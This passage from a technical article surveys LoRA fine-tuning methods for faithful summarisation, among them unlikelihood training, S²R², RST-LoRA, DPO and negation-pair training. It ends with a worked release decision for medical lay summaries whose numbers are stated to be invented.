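These are the scores on chats. GPT-4o graded consistency with the source from 1 to 5, and AlignScore served as a second check.

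| Training | 1 billion weights: grade | 1 billion: AlignScore | 8 billion weights: grade | 8 billion: AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful summaries only | 4.035 | 0.868 | 4.581 | 0.900 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.094 | 0.873 | 4.641 | 0.918 |
| Unlikelihood | 4.166 | 0.896 | 4.749 | 0.918 |
| Task vector negation | 4.010 | 0.878 | 4.760 | 0.928 |

Most of the gains are modest. GPT-4o both marked the mistakes and graded the results, so the adapters may partly have learned to match its judgments, but AlignScore also rose. Unlikelihood training is the safest of the three methods because it improved both models on both measures and its weight is easy to set.

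Huang and colleagues didn't count reversals or misattributions separately, but one of their examples involves a misattribution. In a chat, Robert offers to pick up balloons and asks Pam to text him the store's address. The adapter trained only on faithful summaries wrote that Robert helped "by providing the address of the store". After unlikelihood training, the model correctly wrote that he requested it. If a team's reviewers already mark faulty claims and record the exact words, the team has the data for this method.

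### Consistent outputs and central passages

A typing error or a synonym in the source can change a summary's meaning. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, trained LoRA summarisers to resist this. Their method, S²R², runs the model on the original source and on an altered copy, divides the text into segments, and penalises differences between the two runs' internal representations, more heavily in the segments that differ most. It also penalises large adapter weights.

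The results on meaning are mixed. With Mistral-7B on biomedical articles, S²R² kept the adapter far smaller than a rival method, but its summaries changed more when the source changed. The average difference, measured with BERTScore, was 0.553, against 0.488 for the rival. With a smaller model on the same kind of article, S²R² had by far the lowest difference.

A model that reverses a finding in its summaries of both versions of the source still gets a perfect score. One of the alterations deletes random words, and if it deletes "not", a faithful summary should change. Li and colleagues didn't compare the summaries' claims with the sources or count reversals. S²R² is therefore better suited to handling messy input, such as scanned documents, than to improving fidelity in general.

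Liu and Demberg's RST-LoRA uses the structure of long documents. It draws on rhetorical structure theory, which divides a text into central passages and others that support them. A parser estimates how central each passage is and how it relates to the rest, and the adapter gives central passages more weight:

y = W₀x + BA(x ⊙ (1 + γ))

The vector γ holds the parser's estimates, and ⊙ denotes multiplication of matching entries. With the 13-billion-weight model Vicuna, RST-LoRA scored 47.45 in ROUGE-1 on legal cases, compared with 46.32 for plain LoRA. Human raters also graded, on a scale of 1 to 5, the faithfulness of summaries of ten book chapters. RST-LoRA's summaries averaged 3.17, compared with 2.50 for plain LoRA, 2.77 for full fine-tuning and 4.67 for summaries written by people.

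The ten documents included no legal texts, and the raters gave overall grades without counting misattributions. The method might make misattributions more common, because the usual scheme for labelling such structures treats a phrase like "counsel argued that" as supporting material and the argument itself as central. Giving central passages extra weight would emphasize the argument more than the name of the person who made it.

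### Preference pairs and negation pairs

Preference training shows a model two outputs for the same source and teaches it to favour one. The most common form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), lowers

L = −log σ(β[log(p(y₊)/p₀(y₊)) − log(p(y₋)/p₀(y₋))])

where y₊ is the faithful summary, y₋ the faulty one, p the probability from the model in training, and p₀ the probability from a frozen copy. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength. If training starts from the unadapted model, LoRA makes the frozen copy free, because switching off the adapter restores it.

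The ordinary loss is averaged over all the tokens, so a change to one claim barely affects it. In the mortality example, the good and bad models differed by only 0.022 in average loss over 100 tokens. Pairs of summaries that differ in a single claim solve this problem, because the words before the difference have the same probability in both summaries and cancel out. With the correct and reversed sentences as a pair, the log odds in favour of "not" are about 2.2 for the good model and −2.2 for the bad one, and only the few words that follow can obscure the difference.

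Direct preference optimization (DPO) rewards the gap in likelihood between the accurate summary and the faulty one, so training can make the accurate summary less likely too, as long as the faulty one falls further. After a stage of preference training, Tulu 3 reversed far more of the claims it rejected, so the training pairs should reward reporting a source accurately even when its claims are unwelcome.

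Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, compared DPO with other ways of training on negation. They first asked models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then added "not". Depending on the model, 37% to 71% of the originally correct answers stayed the same, such as "Madrid" when asked which city is not the capital. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the strongest models tested, repeated its original answer in about 40% of cases. Models failed more often when they had been more confident in the original answer.

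The researchers trained Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights on pairs of questions with and without a negation. Their own method, ALiT, requires a larger change in the model's preferences when its original answer was more confident. These percentages are for five test sets that the training didn't cover.

| Training | Answer changed under negation | New answer of the right kind | Variety of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
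| None | 46.9 | 96.6 | 80.1 |
| ALiT | 85.0 | 97.6 | 76.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86.5 | 99.1 | 39.1 |
| Unlikelihood | 89.4 | 57.7 | 84.5 |
| DPO | 99.2 | 52.6 | 83.7 |

DPO almost eliminated repeated answers, while ordinary fine-tuning kept producing the same few, so a count of repeats alone would have favoured DPO. But nearly half of DPO's new answers were of the wrong kind, for instance something other than a city.

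This study measured failures of negation directly, but not in summaries. A summariser has to carry over a "not" already in its source, which may be easier than finding a city that isn't Madrid. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that open models contain parts that process negation correctly, but that attention in later layers overrides them with simple shortcuts. If the same is true in summarising, a small adapter might be enough to correct the fault, though this needs testing.

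Training on negation pairs can also seem to work better than it does. *CXR-ContraBench* (2026) tests models that answer multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays and tend to pick "No X" when X is visible. After LoRA training on 4,000 examples, two models made no such reversals in any of four set-ups. Their training loss was close to zero, and the paper cautions that they may have learned the test's format without learning negation in general. A developer who trains on negation pairs should therefore test with other wordings, such as "failed to", "without" and "no difference between the groups".

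### A release decision

Suppose a publisher wants lay summaries of medical reviews (all numbers in this example are invented). Before testing, it sets limits on errors according to how much harm they could do. It wants 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of summaries contain a grade 2 error, which could lead to a wrong decision, and that fewer than 6% have a grade 1 error as their worst. Because its readers can't follow the original reviews, it also requires that no more than 25% of the words come from runs of ten or more words copied from the source.

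After each change, reviewers read summaries of the same 200 documents.

| Version | Worst error is grade 2 | Worst error is grade 1 | Reversals and misattributions | Copied words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best prompt, no adapter | 4 | 15 | 3 | 12% |
| Adapter, original references | 6 | 24 | 3 | 8% |
| Adapter, cleaned references | 3 | 13 | 3 | 14% |
| The same, earlier checkpoint | 2 | 11 | 2 | 15% |
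| Unlikelihood training, heavy weight | 0 | 4 | 0 | 63% |
| Unlikelihood training, light weight | 0 | 7 | 0 | 19% |

The first adapter does worse than a good prompt, so the publisher shouldn't release it, even if its summaries are well written. Cleaning the references halves the number of faulty summaries but doesn't reduce reversals and misattributions. The publisher would miss this if it recorded only totals. The differences between neighbouring rows are too small to be sure of, but the publisher can still use them to decide what to try next.

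The heavily weighted version has the fewest errors because it mostly copies. Checkers tend to accept copied sentences, and real systems also drift toward copying. Training on Hegselmann and colleagues' cleaned references led to more unexplained jargon. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) reports that training Vicuna-7B to stick to supplied texts made it more faithful but lowered its scores for following instructions by 37.9%. Shorter answers explain only part of this drop, since scores still fell by 22.0% among answers of similar length. Copying also doesn't guarantee fidelity, as the temple case showed.

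The publisher should first reduce the weight, as in the last row. It should also look at the faithful examples in its training set. If a strict checker selected them, it probably favoured those that stayed closest to the source, and the model learned from them to copy the source. Adding faithful summaries in plain words should help. If no version can meet both the error limits and the copying limit, the publisher could release the copied passages as labelled extracts and have a person write the lay summary.

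In this case the lightly weighted version goes on to a final test with 600 new documents. Reviewers find one summary with a grade 2 error and 24 whose worst error is grade 1. If they noticed every error, the upper limits on the error rates are 0.8% for grade 2 and 5.6% for grade 1, so the version passes. A second summary with a grade 2 error would have raised the grade 2 limit to 1.05%, and the version would have failed. The publisher couldn't discard that result and try another 600 documents. It could add 600 more and count all 1,200, in which case up to six grade 2 errors would be allowed, but testing a second time slightly raises the chance of passing a bad system.

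The final test takes 150 hours of reading at 15 minutes per summary, roughly the pace of Hegselmann and colleagues' students, so only one version is tested. The publisher has to repeat the test after changing the base model, its compression, the prompt or the kind of document, because any of these can change the error rate even if the adapter stays the same. The publisher can add errors that readers report after release to the training pairs and the set of planted errors, but the next final test needs documents that nobody has used to improve the system.
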